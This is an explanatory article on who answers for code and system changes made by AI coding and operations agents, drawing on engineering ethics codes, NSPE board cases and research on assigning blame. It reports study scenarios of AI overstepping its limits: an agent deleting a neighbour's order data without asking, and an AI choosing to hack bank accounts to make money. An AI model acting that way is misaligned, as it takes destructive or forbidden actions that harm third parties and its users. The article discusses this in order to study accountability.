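# Professional accountability for engineers who delegate work to coding and operations agents

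## How work is delegated to agents and what it means to answer for it

Professional accountability for delegated engineering work concerns who must answer when software written by an AI agent, or a live system changed by one, goes wrong. Engineers have long handed work to colleagues, contractors and scripts. They now also describe tasks in ordinary language to AI agents, which carry them out over many steps and can often run commands on real machines.

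A *coding agent* writes and changes code and proposes the result on a person's behalf. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines it as a large language model combined with a generic coding harness. The harness is the ordinary program that lets the model open files, run commands and read the results. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool are examples of coding agents. An *operations agent* inspects or repairs systems that customers already use, changes their settings, or releases new versions to them. One product can do both jobs, depending on the access its users give it. The *delegating engineer* is the person who gives the agent its task and submits or releases the result.

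Coding agents are now everyday tools. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), from JetBrains, which sells such agents, reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. In it, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that developers in the same survey estimated that agents had written an average of about 47% of their work code outright in the previous month. Around 22% put the share above 80%. These estimates are rough: the averages for agent-written, assisted and manual code add up to 112% because JetBrains used the midpoints of answer ranges. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives a lower figure from a survey of more than 30,000 people, with 66% of those who use AI using coding agents. *From Delegation to Action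 Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier Stack Overflow surveys in which use rose from 31% of developers in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026.

Only 20% of the developers in Stack Overflow's survey who work with AI use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the ones users depend on. So most delegation still happens at a stage where someone could catch a mistake before it reaches a customer.

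### One change, from task to deployment

Suppose an online shop loses sales because requests to its payment provider sometimes time out, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix this. The change passes through the nine events that Farrag and Saber (2026) use in *Where Accountability Lives* to map who is responsible for what.

Delegation begins with *task assignment*. The engineer writes "retry payment requests that time out" and points the agent at the shop's code. The instruction doesn't say that a customer must never pay twice, which a colleague on the payments team would take for granted. The agent then proposes a *plan*, which the engineer accepts or corrects. Here the plan seems sensible: wait two seconds, try again, and give up after three attempts. Ververs and colleagues studied the published work of four prominent early adopters from 2025 and found that agents drafted specifications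 and suggested alternatives, while the engineers kept decisions about architecture and system boundaries for themselves.

*Authorship* is writing the change itself. The agent edits the payment code and a file that sets how long the shop's network waits before cutting a connection. That file is *infrastructure as code*, a description of servers, networks and access rules that software uses to build or alter the real ones, so editing a few words can reconfigure a live system. While working, the agent may ask for permission to run a command or read a file. Permission for one such act is *action approval*. It differs from approval of the code because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the finished code.

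Next the agent opens a *pull request*, a proposal that shows colleagues which lines would change before anything enters the team's shared code. *Automated checks* then build the code, test it and scan it for known faults. The shop's tests use a simulated payment provider that sometimes times out, but never after taking the money, so every test passes.

In *review*, a second engineer reads the change and comments on it. *Approval* is a separate click that records consent and, under many teams' rules, allows the next step. A person can approve without having read much, and in some products a program reviews or even approves the change. The shop's reviewer reads the retry logic, finds it tidy and approves. *Merge* adds the change to the shared code, and *deployment* puts that code into production. Deployment may happen days after the merge, and whoever starts it may know nothing about this particular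 change. At some companies, software deploys each merged change with no further human decision.

Then one evening the payment provider slows down. It charges customers but confirms the payments late, so the new code treats them as failed, and several hundred people pay two or three times.

The people involved so far may all be asleep when the failure happens. Engineers take turns being *on call*, which means responding when a live system fails, and tonight's engineer may never have seen the retry code. That engineer must decide under time pressure whether to undo the deployment, switch payments off, or let an operations agent attempt a repair, and becomes one more person who might be blamed. Some days later the team writes a *postmortem*, a review of what happened and why, in which they trace the double charges back to the simulated provider and the one-line task. To do this, they depend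 on records of the earlier events, such as the wording of the task, the commands the agent ran and the reviewer's comments.

### Five things "responsible" can mean

If a customer asks who was responsible, the shop's staff could give several true answers, because the word covers at least five things:

- Having caused the failure. The retry code caused it, and so did the slow evening, and so in a way did the simulated provider that hid the fault. Causes need not be people, and an agent's output can plainly be one.
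- Having had the duty to prevent it. This depends on roles that the shop fixed beforehand. If its rules say that a payments specialist reviews every change to payment code, and nobody asked one, then the lapse lies with whoever had to ask.
- Owing an explanation. The delegating engineer may have to tell a manager why the task said nothing about double payment, even if the answer turns out to be a good one.
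- Deserving blame. That takes a fault: the person knew or should have known of the danger and could have acted otherwise. A reviewer who had ten minutes for four hundred changed lines has a defence that a reviewer who never opened the change lacks.
- Paying. The shop owes its customers refunds whether or not any employee did anything wrong.

Courts and tribunals often settle only who pays. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, recount the case of Jake Moffatt, who relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812. It did not decide which employee, if any, should have checked the chatbot's answers.

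Writing about agents tends to shift between different senses of "responsible". *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the language model "responsible for accepting and responding to prompts", on the ground that it does not have to, and then assigns "ultimate responsibility" to the agent's owner. The word means little more than causation when applied to the model, but for the owner it seems to mean answering for the result and perhaps paying. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, goes further and describes delegation, whether to humans or AI, as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. An engineer can transfer authority to an agent by giving it permission to deploy, but whether accountability can go with it depends on what accountability is.

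### Why an agent cannot be the one who answers

In a widely used definition from the study of public administration, Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum (*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007). The forum may be a person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court. The actor must explain to the forum what it did and why. The forum can question and judge that explanation, and its judgement can have consequences for the actor, from a fine to a damaged reputation.

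Bovens was writing about European officials, but the parts of his account fit an engineering team well enough. The actor can be a person or an organisation, so an engineer can be an actor answering to a manager while the shop is an actor answering to a court. The forum need not be the actor's boss and can be a professional association, for example. Bovens also insists that consequences must be possible, even if the forum never imposes any, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Openness is not enough either, because an organisation can disclose information without anyone in particular examining it. By that test, a complete log of an agent's commands is useful evidence but falls short of accountability if no one has a duty to read it.

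An agent asked why it added retries can return a fluent paragraph that resembles an explanation. Medsker and Virmani warn that a system can fabricate such accounts after the fact, which is a reason to check them against logs from the time. People fabricate too, so unreliability alone would not disqualify an agent from being held accountable. An agent is disqualified because it has no duty it could breach and no job, licence, reputation or money that a forum could put at stake. A company can withdraw an agent, narrow its permissions or retrain the model. Those may be sensible repairs, but the people who own or use the agent bear the loss. Today's coding agents have no assets of their own to lose, though a future legal system might give some to AI systems, and the argument would then need to be reconsidered.

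Developers mostly seem to think that humans remain accountable for work they delegate to agents. In their exploratory study, Ververs and colleagues found that accountability was "firmly human" among early adopters in 2025 and still fundamentally human in a 2026 survey, although agents were much more involved in the work by then.

### The responsibility gap

If the agent cannot answer for its work, a person or organisation has to, but there may be nobody who can fairly take the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the classic argument that this sometimes happens. On this view, a person can justly be held responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control because the manual describes what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described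 therefore accepts responsibility for the results, and if the machine departs from the manual, responsibility passes to the manufacturer. This division of responsibility fails when a machine learns in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The *responsibility gap* consists of cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

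Coding agents fit the argument imperfectly because, unlike the lift, the model inside one usually stays fixed while it works. But the argument depends on the loss of prediction, and an engineer can't look up in a manual what code an agent will write in response to a given sentence. Matthias also considers the obvious remedy, having a human expert verify each output, but dismisses it in a footnote because nobody would need the machine if every machine could have its own expert. The example is a program that detects cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. The dismissal is too quick for software, where the experts exist and reading a change may take less time than writing it. It still has some force, because delegation saves less the more closely an engineer must check the agent's work.

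The usual reply is that people chose the tool, its scope and its safeguards. Medsker and Virmani argue that when an agent deletes a production environment, a human has defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes the same point about the objectives and boundaries of language models. Wood (2024), writing about autonomous weapons, holds that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers, but treats this as a separate matter.

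The argument that people chose to use an agent, and so must answer for everything that follows, works well for duties and explanations. If one person let an agent edit payment code and another built an unrealistic test, a manager can ask both of them why. Blame is probably a separate matter, since a person can choose a tool sensibly, set reasonable limits and still be unlucky. The argument also attributes a great deal to one decision when several people made decisions. The vendor trained the model, a manager bought it, another team set its permissions, and the delegating engineer wrote one sentence. Moving from "people chose this" to "the engineer nearest the failure chose this" risks creating what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system over which they had little control.

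Goetze (2022) argues that computing professionals have a moral obligation to take responsibility for harm an autonomous system caused, even if perhaps no human deserves blame for it, because of the special connection between their agency and the systems they develop. On that view, the duty to explain and put things right does not depend on a finding of fault. However, the argument concerns those who develop autonomous systems, so it applies more directly to the vendor's engineers than to the shop's.

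The gap would be worse if an agent had no owner to ask, a possibility that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes for agents whose makers nobody can identify. An agent working in a company's code normally has an account holder, an employer and a vendor's contract behind it, so several parties could answer for it. The unsettled question is which person or body is responsible for what at each stage, from wording the task to deployment, on-call response and the postmortem.

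## What professional codes require of an engineer who delegates

Professional codes for engineers long predate coding agents, but some of the duties they set cover work that somebody else drafted. The main code for software is the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society adopted jointly in the late 1990s. The full text, in the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, has 80 clauses under eight principles, and none of them mentions AI. It applies to anyone who claims to be a software engineer, including managers. According to the preamble, the Code is not "a simple ethical algorithm", and the words "as appropriate" qualify nearly every list of clauses, so applying it to the online shop's payment retries takes some judgement.

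### The Software Engineering Code applied to one change

Clause 1.01 requires engineers to accept full responsibility for their own work. The Code doesn't define "their own work", but the shop's delegating engineer would struggle to argue that it excludes the agent's code, because the engineer chose the task, accepted the plan and submitted the result. Clause 7.03 also forbids taking undue credit, so an engineer who presents the change as theirs at a performance review can't easily disown it after the double charges. Others can still share responsibility, since the approval was the reviewer's own work and the unrealistic test was the work of whoever built it. Clause 1.01 doesn't help to divide the blame among them.

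Under clause 1.03, an engineer who approves software needs a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specifications, has passed appropriate tests and will not harm privacy, quality of life or the environment. These are separate conditions. The retry code passed every test and did what the one-line task described, but it wasn't safe, and the tests weren't appropriate for code that moves money because they never simulated a late confirmation. The clause clearly covers the reviewer who clicked "approve". If a program approves the software, the Code can apply only to the people who set up the program and decided to rely on it.

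Under clause 3.10, engineers must ensure adequate testing, debugging and review of software on which they work. An engineer can ask an agent to write the tests and still comply, but can't assume that the tests are good. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests from the same one-line task, the tests will probably miss whatever the task left out. Under clauses 3.07 and 3.08, engineers should also strive to understand the specification fully, and ensure that it is well documented and satisfies the users' requirements. An engineer who leaves a requirement such as "never charge anyone twice" out of the task falls short of these clauses before the agent has written anything.

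Clause 4.02 lets engineers endorse a document only if they supervised its preparation or are competent in its subject, and agree with it. The clause could be read loosely to accept supervision alone, but clauses 2.01 and 3.04 require competence anyway. Elsewhere the Code refers to "software and related documents", so clause 4.02 probably covers the agent's plan and its description of the pull request rather than the code itself. If the agent writes in the description that the retries are safe, an engineer who submits the description unread has endorsed that statement. Under clause 7.08, an engineer who knows little about payments should ask a colleague who is competent in that area.

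Engineers remain responsible for code after it is merged. Clause 6.08 makes them responsible for detecting, correcting and reporting errors in software on which they work, whether or not they introduced them. An engineer at the shop who learns a month later that the provider sometimes confirms payments late has to report it, even though an agent wrote the code and a colleague approved it. Clause 3.15 demands the same professionalism for maintenance as for new development. Communications of the ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* explains that maintenance is more likely to get only local scrutiny, so its quality depends more on the person doing it. Small fixes like the payment retries are this kind of maintenance.

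Managers have their own duties under Principle 5, and an employer who holds an engineer to clause 1.01 has to accept those duties too. Clause 5.01 requires effective procedures for promoting quality and reducing risk, so the shop's manager has to explain why no procedure sent payment changes to a specialist. Clause 5.02 requires managers to tell engineers about a standard before holding them to it. A manager breaks this clause by announcing only after an incident that engineers should have read every line an agent wrote, even if the rule is sensible. Clause 5.11 forbids asking engineers to do anything inconsistent with the Code, and a target for merged changes that leaves a reviewer ten minutes for four hundred lines comes close to doing so. Clause 5.10 requires due process when somebody accuses an engineer of breaking the Code or company policy, which matters most after an incident.

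The ACM also has a general Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, revised in 2018, for everyone in computing. Principle 2.5 asks for thorough evaluation of systems and their risks, with extraordinary care over machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the people responsible must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. This seems to apply to the agent as well as to its code, because a vendor can change how an agent handles the same task by replacing the model behind it. Principle 2.6 requires professionals to work only within their competence, and Principle 2.4 asks them to accept and provide professional review. Under Principle 1.2, those responsible for unintended harm must undo or mitigate it as far as possible, which for the shop means refunds and a repair.

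### A well-founded belief about code that nobody wrote

When a colleague wrote the code, a reviewer's belief that it was sound could rest partly on the colleague's understanding. A reviewer with doubts about the payment retries could ask what would happen if the provider took the money but responded late. The reviewer had reason to trust the answer, because the colleague had worked through the code line by line and would be embarrassed to get it wrong. An agent's answer doesn't give that assurance, so the reviewer's belief has to rest on evidence about the code itself.

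Good evidence that code works would have come out differently if the code had been faulty. The shop's tests don't meet this standard because they would have passed whether or not customers were charged twice. The evidence must also be partly independent of the agent's work, because a second agent that checks the change against the same one-line task may well miss the same fault. A machine-checked proof that code meets its specification is stronger evidence than any reading of the code, but it would not have helped if the specification left out double payment. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a failure would do, so a change to a button's colour needs far less than a change to card charges.

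Engineers have less reason to trust an agent's unread change than the other unread code they have always relied on. Probably nobody at a software shop has inspected the output of its compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, or most of the free libraries the shop uses. But a very large number of programs go through the same compiler, so its faults tend to come to light. An agent's change is new each time, and good results on other tasks are weaker evidence about this one. A team that had measured how often an agent's routine library updates fail could still reasonably approve more of them after a light reading, but it could infer little from those figures about a change to payment code.

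Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, explains how North Carolina's licensing board for engineers and surveyors applies its rules to AI. Licensees must be able to answer questions about the professional judgements in their work, which is also a usable test for the shop's reviewer. The reviewer might be asked why the code waits two seconds, why it tries three times, and what happens if the first charge went through. A reviewer who can't answer without going back to the agent has probably approved the change because it looked tidy.

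### A licensed engineer and two AI drafts

Licensed engineers vouch for certain plans with a personal seal, so the profession has had to decide what they must do before sealing work that others drafted. The Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on such cases. The opinions are guidance, since state licensing boards decide who may practise.

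In Case 24-2, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a client hired an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", to write a report on a newly recognised contaminant and to prepare plans and specifications for changes to groundwater infrastructure at a site. The report included an analysis of groundwater data from the site, which Engineer A had observed for over a year. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to check the drafts had retired. Engineer A used AI for both jobs, including a drafting tool that was new to the market and that Engineer A had never used.

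Engineer A reviewed the draft report more carefully than the draft plans. For the report, Engineer A supplied the client's information, refined the prompts, checked key facts against journal articles and searched for copied phrases. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The client sent the plans back after finding that they had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

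The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, much as one would an intern's draft, so the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control. But Engineer A had entered the client's private information into the AI software without permission and had left out necessary technical citations. On the plans, the board found that Engineer A acted unethically by failing to keep *responsible charge* of the drafting tool and its output before sealing the plans and handing them over, though using the tool was not unethical in itself. Nobody had built anything from the plans, so the board was judging how Engineer A worked rather than how much harm resulted.

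In its reasoning about the report, the board treated putting data into an "open-source interface" as equivalent to placing it in the public domain. That part of its reasoning doesn't hold for software in general, because a firm can run open-source software on its own machines and keep the data private. The duty behind the finding still applies to work with coding agents. Clauses 2.03 and 2.05 of the Software Engineering Code likewise require authorisation to use an employer's property and protection for confidential information, and an engineer who uses an agent on customer records has to consider both.

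The board was less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, it wrote that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents, which warranted disclosure under the rule about giving credit. But it formally concluded that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. The conclusion presumably takes precedence. Telling the client can take very little effort. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a study of engineering firms, includes a short statement that AI tools supported the analysis and drafting and that the author remains responsible for the conclusions.

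The board drew on three earlier cases. It cited Case 83-3 for the duty to acknowledge others' significant contributions, and based its remarks on disclosure on that duty. In Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, the board allowed engineers to seal drawings that they or people under their direction had made with computer-aided design software, if they had checked the drawings "in some detail". It also warned that engineers might adopt a solution they neither prepared nor fully understood because the system had served them well before. Something very similar can happen when an engineer has had a good month with a coding agent. In Case 98-3, NSPE's *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, a chemical engineer bought a CD-ROM whose advertisement promised that anyone could design a highway by pointing and clicking, and began offering construction design services. The board found this unethical because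 a product cannot supply competence that its user lacks. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has never managed a database should not release an agent's changes to one that customers depend on, at least without help from someone who has.

### Whether code review would count as responsible charge

NSPE's *Responsible Charge* describes an engineer in responsible charge as one who is actively engaged from conception to completion and makes the engineering decisions personally or through people under their direction. An engineer who only reviews documents after others have prepared them, with no involvement in the design, is not in responsible charge. In NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* (Case 20-2), a public agency had decided how to repair its underground pipes and hired a firm to draw up the plans. A qualified engineer at the firm directed the drafting and reviewed the drawings,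 but had made none of the design decisions and lacked the data to verify them. The board decided that it would be unethical for the engineer to seal the plans.

Ordinary code review would not meet this test. The shop's reviewer saw the change only after the agent had finished it, didn't choose the approach and may never have seen the task. That isn't necessarily a problem, because teams usually expect the author of a change to be in charge and the reviewer to provide a second check. The danger in delegation is that the engineer treats the agent as the author and leaves the checking to the reviewer, so that nobody is in charge of the work.

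An engineer who delegates to an agent could meet this standard. In Case 24-2 the board compared using AI to giving an intern a problem, where the engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations and makes sure to understand the result before accepting it. An engineer who writes down that no customer may pay twice, corrects the agent's plan, reads the change and tests late confirmations has done roughly that. The shop's engineer, who wrote one line and accepted the first plan, was involved from the start, but probably not enough.

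Licensed engineers don't all agree on how involved they must be in work they seal. NSPE's *Signing/Sealing Documents Following Company Reorganization* describes a case in which technicians inspected and photographed sites with no professional engineer present. A competent engineer then carefully reviewed their material and certified that the evaluations followed engineering principles, and the board found this ethical. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Code of Ethics* lets engineers approve or seal work that they have prepared or reviewed, or that is under their responsible charge. Under that wording, a genuine review is enough. The report in Case 24-2 also fits the strict definition awkwardly, because it differed from the plans mainly in how thoroughly Engineer A checked the draft afterwards.

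NSPE's board has also relaxed its own standard before. Its Case 86-2 concerned a chief engineer who sealed plans without checking them in detail because the firm had too many projects and he trusted the people he had hired. The board found this unethical, reading the code so literally that an engineer would have had to do every task personally. After complaints that ordinary practice didn't work that way, the board said in Case 90-6 that a code must not impose an impossible standard, and accepted plans that the engineer had checked in some detail. It no longer required engineers to do the work personally, but it still required them to check it. A reviewer with forty agent-written pull requests waiting is in much the same position as the chief engineer. A standard that follows common practice could still slip if skimming becomes common.

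Applying responsible charge to every software change would be excessive. A team can undo many bad deployments in minutes, but it can't fix a badly built bridge that quickly. North Carolina's guidance also requires that work be reproducible without AI, which teams whose agents write around half of their code would struggle to achieve. The stricter standard seems reasonable for changes to payments, medical records or access rules, and a team can come closer to it by showing the reviewer the task and the plan before the agent starts.

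### New rules on AI in engineering and computing

The UK's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) has gone further than NSPE. ICE (2026) put a code into effect on 24 March that includes the sentence "Accountability cannot be delegated to technologies such as artificial intelligence". Members must disclose the level of their AI use, whereas NSPE's board only encouraged disclosure. Any use of AI must be proportionate to the risk and have clear benefits over other methods. Supervisors must accept responsibility for the work of the people they manage, have the expertise to oversee it, and pay particular attention to AI-aided work. Most of these requirements appear in guidance notes, but ICE can discipline members and warns that departing from the guidance is likely to breach a rule.

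Software teams could most usefully borrow the requirement that supervisors have enough expertise, because it covers managers who tell a team to use agents but can't judge what the agents produce. ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) is shorter and more general. It states that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement, and that civil engineers must keep responsibility for design, construction, operation and maintenance.

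The computing codes have changed less. In late November 2026, the IEEE Computer Society was still publishing the 1999 text of the Software Engineering Code. But Milburn (2026), in *ISC2 launch a global code of conduct for cybersecurity professionals*, reported in March that ISC2, a nonprofit cybersecurity body, had introduced a new Code of Professional Conduct, partly in response to ethical problems that AI creates. According to CIO Influence, nearly 1,400 professionals contributed to it. The 1999 software code covers delegated work fairly well without mentioning AI, so its age may matter less than having no one to enforce it.

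### Unlicensed engineers and unenforced codes

Most software engineers are not licensed, and a professional society has little power over someone who never joined it. Under the Software Engineering Code, engineers are supposed to report serious violations to "appropriate authorities", but most software work has no licensing authority. The council that writes US licensing examinations introduced one for software engineering in 2013 and discontinued it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it in its first five sittings. The Code alone doesn't hold most engineers to account by Bovens' test, which requires that somebody be able to impose consequences.

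Licensing gives a code consequences. North Carolina's board can restrict what a licensee may practise, or order more education or a new examination, and Evans tells licensees that they bear the burden of demonstrating responsible charge. But few licensees face enforcement. The board had more than 41,000 licensees and 164 cases in its 2025 financial year. About a third of the cases concerned people without a licence. The rest amount to roughly one case for every 390 licensees, and a case isn't yet a finding of fault. Still, a small chance of losing the right to work may influence engineers more than a code with no penalty.

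NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* asks states to end the exceptions that let some people practise engineering without a licence. In a separate position statement, NSPE argues that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. As a society of licensed engineers, NSPE has an interest in extending licensing. Its AI proposal would also leave out most delegated software work, including the shop's payment code, where failure costs money but doesn't endanger anyone.

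*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018) found no evidence that telling people to consider the ACM code persuades them to respond differently to ethical problems at work. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of such problems and asked how they would respond. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code and compared their answers with those of a control group.

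The result is a reason to expect less from a policy of only asking engineers to read a code. It is weaker evidence against codes in general, because the experiment measured what people said they would do in imagined situations after a single instruction. The experiment also predates today's coding agents, and it did not test what happens when an employer adopts a code, trains people in it and attaches consequences to breaking it.

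Defenders of codes can also reply that codes are meant to do more than persuade individuals. The preamble printed in Communications of the ACM says that the Code records the profession's position to support engineers who "need to take positive action", and that it helps define what is improper to ask of them. An engineer who already thinks an approval would be wrong can show clauses 1.03, 5.11 and 5.12 to a manager who wants the change released tonight. Clause 5.12 forbids punishing people for raising ethical concerns. McNamara and colleagues did not test this use.

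A refusal carries more weight when the person refusing could lose a licence by giving in. A licensed engineer can truthfully tell a client, "I could lose my licence for sealing unchecked plans." An unlicensed developer who cites clause 1.03 has to rely on the manager's goodwill. An employer can reduce this difference by writing these clauses into its own rules, which a reviewer can then cite when declining to approve four hundred unread lines.

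## Moral crumple zones and the match between responsibility and control

A licensed engineer in responsible charge both controls the work and answers for it. Automation can separate control from responsibility, and people then tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the best-known account of how this happens. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation rather than the person using it, and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed the technology.

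Elish allows that operators make mistakes, but argues that machines and their designers increasingly control what happens, while rules and public expectations continue to place responsibility on operators. US aviation rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, although software now flies it for most of a trip and overrides the pilot in some modes.

### Two accidents and what the operators could do

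Elish's first main case is the partial meltdown in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Around 4 a.m., two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed, so cooling water drained out of the reactor. Backup pipes couldn't supply water because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

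The operators in the control room had no indicator for the closed valves and no direct reading of the water level. They had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. With alarms going off, they concluded that the reactor had too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted. The operators had the authority to run the pumps but lacked the information they needed to run them well. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

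Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor.

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed while flying from Brazil to France in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The controls allowed only one pilot to fly at a time and gave neither any feel for what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the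 stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

This case is harder for Elish's argument, because trained pilots got a basic manoeuvre wrong while they still had enough height to recover. Elish accepts that they had enough information to react, but argues that the system had prepared them badly. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor systems more than they fly. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned the sensors much later in the stories.

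Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer got the blame. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had spent months on the causes. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a well-publicised failure, so a software team should probably be wary of any account of an outage that names a culprit on the first day.

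### Experiments on blaming a person and a machine

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Psychologists have tested a similar idea, mostly with stories about cars. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) had 198 people read six stories about a driver's mistake that caused a crash. Participants blamed machine drivers more than human ones. But in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such research, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) report that this reverses when a partly automated car and its human driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian. People then typically blame the human driver most. They add that the reason for this reversal isn't yet clear and that researchers need to test the effect outside driving.

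*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reports the result closest to a moral crumple zone. Participants accepted that automation had made the driver less aware and less able to intervene, but they still mainly blamed the driver, even if the driver's mind had wandered unintentionally. Earlier studies had found that people shift blame to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the driver has no steering wheel, pedals or other means of overriding the vehicle. So having a control may be enough to keep the blame on someone, even if they can't use it well in practice. An "approve" button on an agent's request could easily have the same effect, though these experiments didn't test that.

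*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. In the first, 302 participants imagined processing bank loans with either an AI system or a colleague. They then learned that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, but not which partner had caused it. On a scale from 0 to 100, they assigned themselves an average of 47.8 points of responsibility when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague. In the other three studies, the gap ranged from about 9 to 14 points. It was similar whether people judged themselves or somebody else, and whether the team had falsified financial data or just mixed up file numbers.

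Participants also saw the AI as less free to act on its own than a human colleague. In the second study, this difference statistically accounted for about 5 points of a 12-point gap. Nyilasy and colleagues think an even split would have been the right answer, since the stories gave no reason to blame either partner. But someone who thinks only people can be responsible could reasonably give the human more. The scale covered only the two partners, so participants couldn't blame the bank or the company that supplied the AI. The researchers didn't preregister any of the four studies, which all used imagined loan decisions.

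In a preregistered experiment, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offered a wider choice. Each of the 199 US participants acted as a juror in two of four cases. In one case, which is close to everyday delegation, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix a slow website and gives it the password to a server shared with a neighbour's electronics shop. The agent finds the disk full, assumes that order data more than a week old is irrelevant, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to the neighbour, who loses $100,000.

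Jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one of their cases. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be legally at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 moved at least part of its share to the user or the victim instead of giving all of it to the company. Some of this is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's share even if their proportions stay the same. After adjusting for that, 26 of 95 answers still moved extra blame to the user or the victim, including 16 that moved it to the user.

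The user in these cases resembles a delegating engineer, but no case included an employer, which is a large omission if the results are applied to software teams. The results still suggest that the nearest person receives some extra blame, but not all of it.

People can also blame an AI directly. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a story in which one party told another to make money, and the second independently decided to hack bank accounts. Participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. The story involved theft rather than an accident, but the result suggests that people notice when an agent chooses a harmful method that nobody asked for. An employer can't discipline the agent, though, so people who first blame the software may then look for a person to blame instead.

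### Four questions about each person's control

These experiments measure how people assign blame, which may differ from how they ought to. Elish's accidents show some of the ways in which operators can lack the knowledge and free choice that Matthias requires for responsibility. They suggest four questions to ask about each person involved:

- **Authority.** Could this person have stopped the act without needing somebody else's permission?
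- **Information.** Did they know what the agent was about to do and what it could damage, or could they have found out with reasonable effort?
- **Time.** Did they have long enough to understand that information and act on it?
- **Choice.** Could they have refused to use the agent for this task, or limited its access, without suffering for it at work?

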